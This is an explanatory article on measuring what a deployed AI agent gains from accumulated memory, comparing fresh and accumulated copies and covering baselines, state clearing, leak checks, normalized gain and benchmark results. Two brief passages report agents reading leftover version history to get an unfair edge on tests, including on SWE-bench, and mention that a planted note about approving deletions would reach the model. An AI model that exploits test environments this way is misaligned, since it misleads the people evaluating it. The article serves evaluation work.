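# Comparing a fresh agent with one that has accumulated memory, to measure what it learned in deployment

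## What a deployed agent keeps between tasks, and why it is compared with a fresh copy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Many agents also save some of what happens and read it again in later tasks, so an agent that has worked for three months can behave differently from the same product on its first day. To measure the effect of the saved material, testers give the same tasks to the used agent and to a copy without that material, then calculate the difference between their scores.

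### The parts of an agent

The base model is the language model inside the agent. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and in the agents discussed here the weights stay fixed during use. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that feed the model its input and carry out its actions. It does not include anything the agent has learned in use.

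The base model works from its context window, the text it can currently read, which includes instructions, the task so far and the output of tools. Each session starts with a new window, so the agent can keep information between sessions only by writing it somewhere else. A memory store holds text or records that the agent saves and can read in later sessions, such as a user's preference or a note on why an attempt failed. A skill library holds procedures or programs that the agent wrote during use and can call again.

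*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging agent memory, lists four conditions that a saved record has to meet. It must survive in storage, reach the context window at the right time, enter the model's reasoning, and improve the result. A store can grow for months and still fail to meet any of these conditions. The framework also covers systems that write experience into the model's weights. These differ because deleting a database would not undo what they had learned.

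When an agent's weights are fixed, its memory store is separate from the model, so people can copy it, empty it or give it to another agent. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback from ordinary work, found that accumulated stores kept their value when other models used them.

### A coding assistant in its third month

A small company might give a coding assistant access to the code for its online shop. In the first week, the assistant runs the tests and they all fail because they need a local database that nobody has started. A developer points this out, and the assistant saves a one-line note. A month later, after several failed attempts, it works out the required order of steps for a software release and saves them as a script. By the third month, it starts the database before testing and handles a release with one call. If the company deleted the note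 and the script, the assistant would probably repeat its first-week mistake, because its weights haven't changed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window but keeps notes from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent saves build commands, debugging insights and preferences through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. Each project has its own folder of notes, and the agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every session.

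Nous Research's Hermes Agent, a personal agent that people can reach through Telegram, Slack or email, also writes its own skills and revises them as it uses them. Its documentation describes an agent that "gets more capable the longer it runs". This empirical claim about stored experience is harder to check than it looks.

### Why a rising score does not settle the matter

Suppose the company's records show that its assistant completed 40% of its tasks in the first month and 55% in the third. The rise could come from the assistant's notes, which are the most obvious explanation, but it could also come from the base model, the software around it, the prompt, the difficulty of the tasks or noise in the scoring. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of performance attribution in *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that persist across sessions.

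The provider may have updated the base model in the second month without changing the product's name. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that such updates cause drift over time that repeated local testing cannot remove. He recommends pinning the model version, or recording that the provider does not offer one to pin. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) isolates the effect by deliberately replacing the model at session 30 and comparing the result with a paired run that keeps the original model.

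The scaffold may also have changed. In Claude Code, one part that may change is the project's instruction file, which people write and every session loads. Anthropic advises users to add to it when the agent repeats a mistake, so the file may well be longer in the third month than in the first, though the agent did not write it. Prompt text alone can change a score considerably. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), an account of building agent memory at IBM, reports results for two agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and had no stored lessons. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates email, payment, shopping and similar applications, one agent completed 79.8% of the 168 tasks and the other 72.0%. The lower-scoring agent had a different prompt template, with a slot for a "playbook" of lessons and a longer set of worked examples.

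The tasks also change over time. Developers find out what the agent is good at and give it more of that work, which raises the completion rate even if the agent has learned nothing. If they instead come to trust it with harder work, the completion rate may stay flat even though the agent has improved.

Scores can also change by chance. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks flipped between pass and fail, while the total barely moved. They now treat differences of under about five tasks, or three percentage points on that test, as noise. Jarmak reaches a similar figure for coding benchmarks from a study of 60,000 agent runs, in which the variation between single runs was large enough to hide a gain of two or three points. A rise of fifteen points is well outside that range if it was measured on several hundred tasks, but if the company counted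 twenty tasks a month, the rise is only three tasks and could be chance.

More months of records would not separate these explanations, because the notes, the model, the prompts and the workload all change over the same period. Xue and colleagues therefore do not use an agent's "cold" scores, which they record at its first contact with a kind of task, as the baseline for what it later learned.

### Two copies on the same tasks

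In the better comparison, two copies of the agent attempt the same tasks at the same time, in the third month. The accumulated instance has the memory store and skill library it built up in use. The fresh instance has the same base model and scaffold and can still save and load notes, but its store starts empty. Emptying a store completely takes some care.

A model update or a new prompt now affects both copies, and both do the same tasks. The remaining difference is the gain, the accumulated instance's score minus the fresh instance's score. If the fresh copy scores 48% today and the accumulated copy 55%, the stored experience accounts for seven points, and the other eight points of the rise since the first month came from something else. The headroom, the best possible score minus the fresh instance's score, is 52 points. Chance still affects the scores, so testers have to repeat the runs.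 Jarmak explains that subtracting the two scores task by task removes the difficulty both copies share, which narrows the margin of error.

The result applies only to the combination of memory store and model tested. Jayaram and colleagues had each model write its own lessons and then gave it all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by 9.5 points, but GLM-5 scored 87.5% both with and without its lessons, even though it could have gained up to 12.5 points.

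*PAST-Bench* applies this design to Hermes. Its 204 sessions fall into 26 families. In most families, an early session gives the agent a fact, a procedure or a correction, and later sessions test whether the agent uses it. Xue and colleagues ran each later session twice, with and without access to what the earlier ones produced, and held the prompt, tools, grader and random seed constant. With that access, Hermes scored higher on all seven base models, by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the direction of Nous Research's claim, but it is little evidence for "the longer it runs", since a family averages about eight sessions and the tasks are synthetic. However, Agent-Zero, another agent framework they tested, scored 0.08 lower with its retained experience than without it.

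The contents of an agent's memory store show what has accumulated, but not whether the agent acts on it. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes a computational chemistry agent with persistent memory, acknowledges this limit in its own analysis, so the researchers replayed tasks with memory on and off. On one task, configuring a docking calculation, two memory-off runs passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four memory-on runs passed all 10. The replay is good evidence that the agent uses what it wrote down, but weaker evidence that it became better at chemistry, because the answer keys came from the store itself.

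Four more terms describe how testers extend the comparison over time. An accumulation run is one complete pass through a sequence of tasks in which the agent builds its store. A snapshot is a dated copy of that store. A probe set is a fixed set of test tasks that testers run on every snapshot and keep out of the agent's memory. During the test the agent works from a frozen store, which it can read but cannot change, so it does not learn from the test. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) follows this pattern through ten rounds of memory updates in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. After each round the agent attempts the full set of held-out tasks with its store frozen, and the test logs never enter later updates.

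### An empty store is not the same as no memory

A second possible comparison copy, the no-memory baseline, is the agent with its memory machinery removed. It is easy to confuse with the fresh instance, which has the machinery but no accumulated memories. The two can score differently because empty machinery still affects how the agent works. It may add instructions about when to take notes, offer the model extra tools, use steps searching an empty folder, or impose a structure on the task that happens to help. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) goes further and says that replacing a complete agent's memory module defines a different system, not another condition of the same one.

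Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, measured all three versions. Their system, Recuris, adds a memory layer to an existing agent. They ran the bare agent, the agent with a starting layer that held nothing learned, and the agent with a layer that earlier failures had shaped. The test was τ²-Retail, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated shop customer. These are the results with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model:

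| Version | Memory machinery | Learned content | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-memory baseline | removed | none | 45.4% |
| Fresh instance | present | none | 50.6% |
| Accumulated instance | present | present | 60.8% |

Against the fresh instance the learned content is worth about 10 points. Against the no-memory baseline it would appear to be worth 15. The 5-point difference between the two baselines is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +11.6, and for three other models the empty layer moved the score by less than one point in either direction. So Yu and colleagues have reason to say that their machinery alone contributes nothing measurable. But they could say so only because they ran the extra condition. (The learned content in this case came from another model's failures, so the last row shows borrowed experience.)

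Even careful work can label the empty layer and the bare agent unclearly. The main results table in the same paper lists GPT-OSS-20B "alone" at 50.6%, which matches the appendix's figure for the empty layer, not the bare agent.

Taking the memory-free baseline from a different scaffold distorts the measured gain even more. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM compared their memory system with a rival called ACE, which scored 80.4% on DeepSeek-V3.2. ACE seems to add only 0.6 points when compared with the IBM agent's memory-free score of 79.8%, but it adds 8.4 points to its own agent's memory-free score of 72.0%. That is close to the 9.5 points that IBM's system added to its own agent. The IBM team concluded that most of the gap in final scores came from the scaffolds, and they now hold the scaffold fixed and vary only the memory.

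The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. A company deciding whether to switch on a memory feature wants to know the effect of the whole feature, so the no-memory baseline suits it. *Magnolia*'s memory-off condition is a baseline of this kind because it removed the agent's rules, store and handover notes together. A tester who wants to know what an agent learned in deployment needs the fresh instance.

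### What a test before release leaves out

People who assess whether an agent is safe to release are testing a fresh instance unless they build up a store themselves, because the agent has no users before release. Xue and colleagues note that the standard agent benchmarks also score each task once, in a fresh session. But a customer some weeks into using Claude Code or Hermes is working with an accumulated instance. The fresh instance has the same weights, but that is little reassurance, since the store is meant to change behaviour while the weights stay the same.

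The IBM team's agent had drawn the same lesson from several past tasks about reading long lists from an application, which was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application's default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last, stopped there, and failed a task that it had passed without the lesson. After the team reworded the lesson by hand, the agent passed the task again. *Magnolia* reports the same pattern, in which errors in the store spread to later work and correcting the store repaired the behaviour with no change to the agent or the model.

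A test on an empty store could not have caught either fault, because the faulty text did not exist yet. Both were failures of competence, but any saved note would enter the context window by the same route, whether it was about page sizes or said that this user always approves deletions.

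## How the fresh copy is made: clearing, withholding and freezing stored state

An agent that has worked for three months also keeps experience outside its memory store, so emptying that store may not produce a fresh instance. Testers first list everything that persists between tasks. They then clone the whole deployment, keep the model version and settings the same in both clones, and change the stored state in one of them. They check that the changed clone can't still access the accumulated experience, then run both clones on the same tasks.

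### Where experience persists

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes eight months of software development on a single codebase, almost all of it through Claude Code. By the end, the agent had 389 curated memory files and a search index of 19,065 passages. The indexing software drew on documents, past transcripts and the project's version history, so a tester who deleted only the 389 files would leave the old conversations searchable. If the tester deleted the index but kept the transcripts, a later maintenance run might rebuild it.

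Jarmak advises engineers to "declare the state that outlives the worker". For a fresh copy, that inventory needs at least these entries:

| Place | What it can carry into a later task | Treatment in the fresh copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Earlier messages, in the open window or in searchable past chats | Start a new session and empty the chat archive |
| Memory records | Notes, lessons, preferences | Use an empty store |
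| Skill files | Scripts and procedures that the agent wrote | Remove these, keep skills that came with the product |
| User profile | Facts about the user from earlier sessions | Return to the default profile |
| Session indices | Search indexes and lists of past sessions | Build new ones from the empty store |
| Saved files | Plans, drafts, handover notes | Remove |
| Caches | Old tool results, saved internal states of the model | Clear |
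| Derived summaries | Condensed versions of other records | Delete along with the records |
| Environment | Code, databases and version history that the agent changed | Same state in both copies |

Conversation history is easy to miss because products load it in different ways. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude searched past chats through visible tool calls, while ChatGPT automatically added details of earlier conversations to the start of every new one. In a product that works the second way, starting a new chat does not clear the history.

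Files can also sit outside the folder a tester would think to clear. According to *Claude Code Memory*, an independent guide to the product, Claude Code saves its automatic notes in the user's home folder, not with the project's code. A tester who downloads a clean copy of the code to the same computer may therefore still be running an agent with three months of notes. Anthropic says that subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for part of a job, can also keep their own notes. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) reports that older releases left entries on disk for helper agents that no longer existed, and that later runs had to deal with these "ghosts".

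*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that deleting a record may not remove its influence from summaries or procedures the agent derived from it. If the shop's assistant once condensed a month of notes into a page of advice, the instruction to start the database may be on that page as well as in the original note.

The environment is the hardest entry to settle. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by previous trials. A fresh instance could recover lost experience in the same way. But the tester cannot undo three months of the agent's changes to the code, because the two copies would then face different tasks. It is better to give both copies the same current code with the revealing history removed. The measured gain then excludes any lasting improvement the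 agent made to the code, since that helps the fresh copy too.

Some persistent material is not experience. The company's instruction file, for example, is part of the scaffold, so it stays in both copies, except for any lines the agent added.

### Cloning the deployment and fixing its settings

Copying the current deployment is safer than reinstalling the product, because a new installation may include a newer scaffold. The model version also needs to be pinned, which researchers do not always manage. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, lists an unpinned model revision among its limitations. If the provider offers no fixed version, testers can at least alternate runs of the two copies over the same hours, so that an update affects both.

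Memory systems often contain another model that people forget to keep at the same version. This embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed only the embedding model in a system that answered 500 questions about past conversations, and accuracy rose from 47.2% to 53.4%. A tester who rebuilt the fresh copy with a newer embedding model could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of experience, or miss a real effect because of it.

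Folder names can affect how an agent behaves. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents would choose Azure, the company's cloud service, without being prompted to. The test ran under a user account called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path. The agent picked Azure, and the team couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway. The article also reports that folder names such as "poc" or "demo" led agents to skip authentication and simplify error handling. So it's a bad idea to call one clone "production" and the other "fresh-test". Microsoft recommends using neutral paths and containers with known tool versions, and recording the environment beside every result.

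The clones also need equal hardware. When Anthropic engineers gave agents up to five times the baseline RAM on 227 coding problems, scores rose by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Clearing the store, blocking reads and blocking writes

Clearing the store produces the fresh instance, so the difference between its score and the experienced agent's estimates the value of everything the agent had accumulated. Creating a new store is usually safer than deleting entries from the old one. Wang created a new store for every question, and *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) created one for every test episode before feeding in that episode's sessions in order.

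Blocking reads, or read-off, leaves the store intact but stops the agent from retrieving anything. This estimates the value of access to memory during the task, which is not quite the same as the value of what the agent had accumulated beforehand. On a long job, a fresh instance can write a note in the first hour and reread it in the third, while an agent with reads blocked cannot. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests memory in robot-control systems, adds that the measured effect includes any change the block makes to the agent's computation, as well as the usefulness of access. For example, an agent that retrieves nothing has a shorter prompt and may take fewer steps.

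One way to keep that machinery running is to replace the stored records with different ones, so that retrieval still returns something. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that its altered memory banks went through an installation routine that the untouched bank skipped, so a difference in results could come partly from the routine. Likewise, if a tester exports and reloads an ordinary agent's store for one copy, the other copy should go through the same steps.

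Blocking writes, or write-off, lets the agent read its existing store but not add to it. If a tester blocks writes for the whole second month and compares the agent with one that kept saving, the difference estimates how much that month's records contributed to performance. *T²Mem* (2026) uses this method on a robot policy that updates an internal memory as it runs. The researchers suppressed writing in some runs and, separately, gave the robot correct, conflicting or empty memory of a demonstration before the same episodes. Testing with conflicting memory is useful because a robot that performs equally well with correct and conflicting memories is probably not using their content.

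### Why removing the tools is a different test

Switching off the memory feature takes one setting and produces the no-memory baseline, but it changes the agent's prompt and behavior as well as its access to stored notes. When a developer gives Claude the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text the model receives before any task) about keeping the memory folder coherent and up to date. With the tool enabled, Claude also checks its memory directory before it starts a task.

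Other scaffolds give more forceful instructions about memory. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a *MEMORY SYSTEM PROMPT* that instructs the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else, to record progress as it works, and to assume that its context might be lost at any moment. Removing the tool removes these instructions as well as the notes, so the difference in scores combines the effects of losing each.

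The tester should empty the store's directory without deleting it. In Anthropic's own file-based version of the tool, the agent's first look at an empty store returns a normal listing with one line for the directory itself. In a home-made version, deleting the directory might cause an error instead, and the agent could spend several steps trying to repair it.

### Clearing the context window as well

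An agent whose store is empty can still have the old conversation in its context window. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference that makes, using 2,240 simulated spacecraft tasks, each with 30 turns of history that the agent reads before it acts. In one pair of tasks, the agent receives the same request to retract a supply line, but the histories differ. In one history, the line had been connected to a port, so the agent should disconnect it. In the other, the connection was only planned, so the agent should stow the line directly.

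The researchers ran each task in the session where the agent had read the history, and again in a new session that kept only its persistent memory. They used Pi, a simple agent framework, either alone or with one of two memory systems. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, stores passages and fetches those closest to the current request, while Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and updates them. These are the mean scores out of 100, without routine background text in the history:

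| Agent | Same session | New session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi alone | 83.12 | 21.10 | 62.02 |
| Pi with RAG | 88.63 | 59.43 | 29.20 |
| Pi with Mem0 | 87.56 | 75.71 | 11.85 |

Mem0 added about 4 points to Pi's score in the same session, but almost 55 after a restart. Pi alone did well in the same session because the answers were still in its context window, which left little for a memory system to add. Testing only in the same session would also have made it harder to choose the better system, because RAG and Mem0 were statistically tied there, while Mem0 led by 16 points in a new session.

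The 55 points may include the effect of Mem0's machinery as well as stored experience, since Pi alone, the no-memory baseline, lacks that machinery. Each condition was also run only once per task. But the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that both copies need a new session. If the accumulated instance keeps its old conversation open, its advantage may come from that conversation rather than from anything it stored. Xue and colleagues cleared the context between sessions in *PAST-Bench* for this reason. Wu and colleagues also emptied the working folders, skills and storage between tasks, so that one task could not help with the next.

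### When the weights have changed

Clearing files works only if the agent's experience is stored in files. Some systems also update the model's weights during use, or update an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The model uses the updated weights every time it runs, so there is no lookup for a tester to block. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that a single lesson is also hard to find and delete, because its effect is spread over many weights.

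The fresh copy therefore needs an empty store and the weights from before deployment, with the original adapter or none. If the operator overwrote the original weights and kept no backup, the tester can't make this copy. If both versions exist, testing the updated weights with an empty store shows how much of the change remains without the notes. That score could be lower than the original model's, since updates that teach a model one fact can damage unrelated abilities.

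### Freezing the store during the test

A fresh instance stops being fresh once it saves something it learned during testing. If the shop's assistant starts with an empty memory and fails a test because the database is off, it may save a note about the problem and start the next task with some of the experience it was supposed to lack. The accumulated instance also changes during testing, and may even save answers to test questions that come up again later.

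*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compared an agent that used Mem0 with a reset copy on the same 50 questions at several stages of training. In its default mode, Mem0 kept saving material during the test, so the two conditions differed slightly even at the first stage, before the agent had learned anything from the training dialogues.

A frozen store prevents this, but if the agent receives an error each time it tries to save a note, it may retry or abandon a method that depends on taking notes. Evaluators can instead let each copy write to a disposable version of its store, then restore the original before the next task. The agent can then use new notes within a task without carrying them into the next one.

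### Checking for leaks

Testers can find obvious leftovers by running a text search of the fresh copy for phrases from the old notes. They also need to question the agent, because the search will miss a paraphrase in a summary or an adapter.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that is a good template. Its code repository had two equivalent login modules, and the team's choice between them was recorded only in the agent's memory, with nothing in the code to reveal it. Each of two models of different strength chose the wrong module in all five runs without the memory and in none with it. Because the answer was nowhere else, a fresh copy that reliably knew it would have shown that memory had leaked into it. A made-up word would be a better leakage check, because a choice between two options is too easy to guess.

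Low scores on questions about the past also suggest that the fresh copy has few other ways to get the answers. In *MemDelta*, the model answered only 2.2% of the questions without access to the earlier conversations. Most real tasks don't allow this check, because a capable model can solve many of them without any notes, so logs matter more there. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that public logs let people assess afterwards how far agents had exploited version history on the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

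The accumulated copy also needs checking, because it may never use its memory. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave coding agents a memory that already held useful content and counted no voluntary memory operations in 114 turns. A comparison under those conditions would find no gain, but only because the agent had not used its notes. *Measure Before You Manage* recommends reporting what stored material each copy received, which would reveal this problem.

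### A worked checklist

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps one notes file and one folder of skills. If the tester wants to know which of them helped, extra copies can have only one of the two cleared. But a note that mentions the release script will then refer to a missing file, and the agent may waste time looking for it. For the main comparison the tester clears both:

1. List the places that could hold experience: the notes file, the skill folder, saved chats, any search index, helper agents' notes, the code's version history and the local database.
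2. Add a made-up word to the notes, such as a nickname for the next release, and let the assistant work normally for a day so that any indexing or summarising runs.
3. Clone the machine twice. Use the same neutral folder names, the same RAM and the same versions of the model, scaffold and embedding model, and turn off automatic updates.
4. In the fresh copy, empty the notes file and remove the scripts that the assistant wrote, but keep the skill folder. Clear the saved chats, indexes, summaries and helper agents' notes. Leave the company's instruction file as it is.
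5. Strip the revealing version history from both copies and stop the local database in both. If it were already running, the note about starting it would make no difference.
6. Search the fresh copy for the wording of the database note and the name of the release script. Then ask both copies for the nickname, which only the accumulated copy should know.
7. Run the same tasks on both copies over the same hours, with a new session for each task. Restore each copy's notes, skills and working files after every task, and read enough of the logs to confirm that the accumulated copy opened its notes and called its scripts.

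## How the gain from memory is calculated

When both copies have run the same tasks, the tester has a pair of scores for every task. The gain on one task is

g = r(accumulated) − r(fresh)

where r is the score, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The gain on the whole test is the average of these differences. A tester can also express it as a share of the improvement that was still possible, or calculate it from something other than success, such as the number of steps the agent took.

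### Pairing the scores

The score on one task depends on how capable the agent is, how easy the task is, and chance. The accumulated copy's score also depends on its store. If these influences simply add up, the two scores are

r(accumulated) = ability + ease of the task + effect of the store + chance

r(fresh) = ability + ease of the task + chance

Ability and ease are the same in both lines, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one line from the other. The difference is the effect of the store on that task, plus chance variation from the two runs.

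Comparing the two copies task by task gives the same average gain as subtracting one overall average from the other, but a different margin of error. Suppose the fresh copy passes 40 of 100 tasks and the accumulated copy passes 55. From the totals alone, the 95% margin on the 15-point gain is about ±14 points, so the true gain could be almost nothing. If the task-by-task comparison shows that 20 tasks changed from fail to pass, 5 changed from pass to fail, and 75 came out the same, the margin falls to about ±9 points, because the two copies passed and failed mostly the same tasks. The tester can also see on which 5 tasks the memory store may have done harm.

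Even with pairing, task difficulty still affects the measured gain. A task that the fresh copy always passes can't show a gain, and neither can one that both copies always fail. If a test consists mostly of such tasks, the measured gain will be small however useful the memory store is.

### Gain as a share of headroom

An agent that rises from 40% to 50% and one that rises from 85% to 95% have both gained 10 points, but the second has closed two thirds of the distance to a perfect score and the first only a sixth. Normalized gain measures this share:

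normalized gain = (mean accumulated − mean fresh) / (maximum − mean fresh)

Normalized gain is the score of the agent with memory minus the fresh agent's score, divided by the maximum score minus the fresh agent's score. If the fresh agent scores 0.40, the agent with memory scores 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so memory produced a quarter of the possible improvement. Richard Hake used this measure in 1998 to compare introductory physics courses, whose students also start from different levels.

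The ratio becomes unstable when the fresh copy is already close to the maximum. These are invented results on 100 tasks:

| Fresh copy passes | Accumulated copy passes | Normalized gain | If the accumulated copy fails one more task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 97 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

One more failure by the copy with memory barely changes the result in the first row but halves it in the third. Luck in the fresh copy's run also affects the result, because its score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the fresh copy in the third row had passed 96 tasks, the normalized gain would be 0.25. If it had passed all 100, the denominator would be zero and the gain would be undefined.

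Normalized losses can also be much larger than normalized gains. The highest possible value is 1, but an agent that falls from 95% to zero has a normalized gain of −19, which would dominate an average over several kinds of task. Even the five-task difference that the IBM team treats as noise would be nearly a quarter of GLM-5's headroom. Testers therefore need to report the raw scores beside the ratio and average over tasks before dividing.

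*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* measures how much of a gain survives a delay by dividing the later gain by the original one. It reports this ratio only if the original gain was positive.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, applied both calculations to frontier models. Their benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains. The tasks in a domain share a hidden structure that the agent has to work out from experience:

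| Domain | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap with the true occupied spectrum |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the code and tests are in two software projects | Share of a 40-step budget saved |
| Cohort studies | 20 reports | What drives survival from a fictional disease | Improvement on a naive estimate |
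| Database exploration | 40 questions | What obscure table and column names mean | Share of a 15-query budget saved |
| Poker | 120 hands | Opponents' fixed habits | Profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | Accuracy of a five-year forecast |

Some of the structure changes during the questions. For example, a migration changes the database after question 20, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

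The team admitted a domain only if agents initially scored well below the maximum, the tasks shared something learnable, and earlier tasks revealed information that would help with later ones. Two or three experts in the field then reviewed the domain. In a talk on the project, published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa said the team did not string together problems from an existing benchmark because designers make those problems independent of one another, so solving one helps little with the next.

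Each agent goes through a domain's sequence of tasks twice. On one pass it keeps its accumulated memory, and on the other the testers wipe that memory between tasks, so it starts each one fresh. Suppose question 8 asks how many purchases in the electronics data are verified. An agent that has learned the table and column names needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh agent needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80, so the gain is 0.07 or 0.13. The gain is larger when the fresh agent gets the answer wrong, because a wrong answer scores zero regardless of how few queries it used.

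The copy that accumulates memory keeps learning throughout the test, unlike an agent whose memory is frozen. It has no experience when it answers the first question and has experience from 39 questions when it answers the last. The reported gain is the average over all 40 questions.

### What the twelve systems scored

The simplest system kept the whole conversation in the model's context window. The notepad system added a page of notes that the model updated at every turn. The others were Mem0; ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons; and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per domain and varied the order of the tasks where the design allowed it, except for Codex, which was too expensive to repeat in full. These are the averages over the six domains, with 95% intervals:

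| System | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
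| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

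The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Plain context beat most of the dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the model tested in the most systems, plain context did much better than ACE and the notepad, and it cost less than a third as much as ACE. But it only tied with Mem0 on gain, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better. Asawa and colleagues' general claim that plain context outperforms dedicated memory is therefore a little too strong.

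The result is also weak evidence of what an agent would keep after a restart, since a new session would erase the conversation, as in the spacecraft tests. Within one long session, plain context is a sensible baseline, because a memory system should do better than leaving the old text in place.

Longer or more varied work may change the ranking. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026), a case study on a database of Formula 1 results, keeps the comparison with a reset agent but reports the last part of a long run separately. It argues that plain context stops being the best mechanism as the transcript grows, because every new question means paying to process all the old ones. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) mixed all six domains with 97 banking tasks into one stream of 398 tasks. Its system chooses a type of memory for each task and decides which tasks should share one. Over five matched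 runs on four models, it scored higher than a single shared history and cost 65–72% less. A shared history is at a disadvantage in a mixed stream because most of the old text concerns other kinds of task, but many real assistants do handle mixed work.

### High gain with low reward

The notepad agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a normalized gain of 18.2% and a normalized reward of only 3.5%. Both figures use the same accumulated scores, but they compare them with different baselines. Gain uses the agent's own score without accumulated experience. Reward uses a fixed outside reference, the score of GPT-5.4 in the plain-context system with a reset between tasks:

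normalized reward = (mean accumulated − reference) / (maximum − reference)

A system that starts far below the reference can improve a lot and still end up near or below it. The two figures for GPT-5.4 with plain context match because both baselines are the same run.

The paper's raw scores show where the notepad agent's gap comes from:

| Domain | Normalized gain (%) | Normalized reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
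| Radio spectrum monitoring | 23 | 23 |
| Codebase adaptation | 8 | −7 |
| Cohort studies | 16 | −79 |
| Database exploration | 11 | 16 |
| Poker | −25 | −2 |
| Sales prediction | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 18.2 | 3.5 |

Almost all of it comes from cohort studies. In that domain, a naive estimate that gives every group of patients the same survival rate scores zero, and the maximum score is 0.162. The notes raised the agent's score from −0.079 to −0.039, which is still below both the naive estimate and the reference score of 0.050. Without this domain, the agent's average gain would be 18.6% and its average reward 20.0%.

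Poker shows the opposite problem. The agent won 2.64 big blinds per hand without notes and 0.96 with them (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The agent's reward is only slightly negative because GPT-5.4's reference score was also low, at 1.11. Reward alone doesn't show that the notes cut the agent's winnings by more than half.

In his talk, Asawa accepted the objection that a weak system can show a high gain because it has so much to learn. He recommends reading gain, reward and cost together. Reward matters more than gain when choosing which agent to use, since the customer gets the final performance. Gain is the right measure of whether the stored experience helped.

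The totals also depend on how the benchmark combines its domains. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists the same 18.2% gain for the notepad agent as the paper does, but a different reward, 13.2%. On GPT-5.4, it also ranks Mem0 (22.4% gain) above plain context (18.9%). Its raw scores for spectrum monitoring match the paper's, so the totals may differ because the domains are combined differently. A ranking that changes this easily is a poor basis for choosing which memory system to buy.

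### Stability and plasticity

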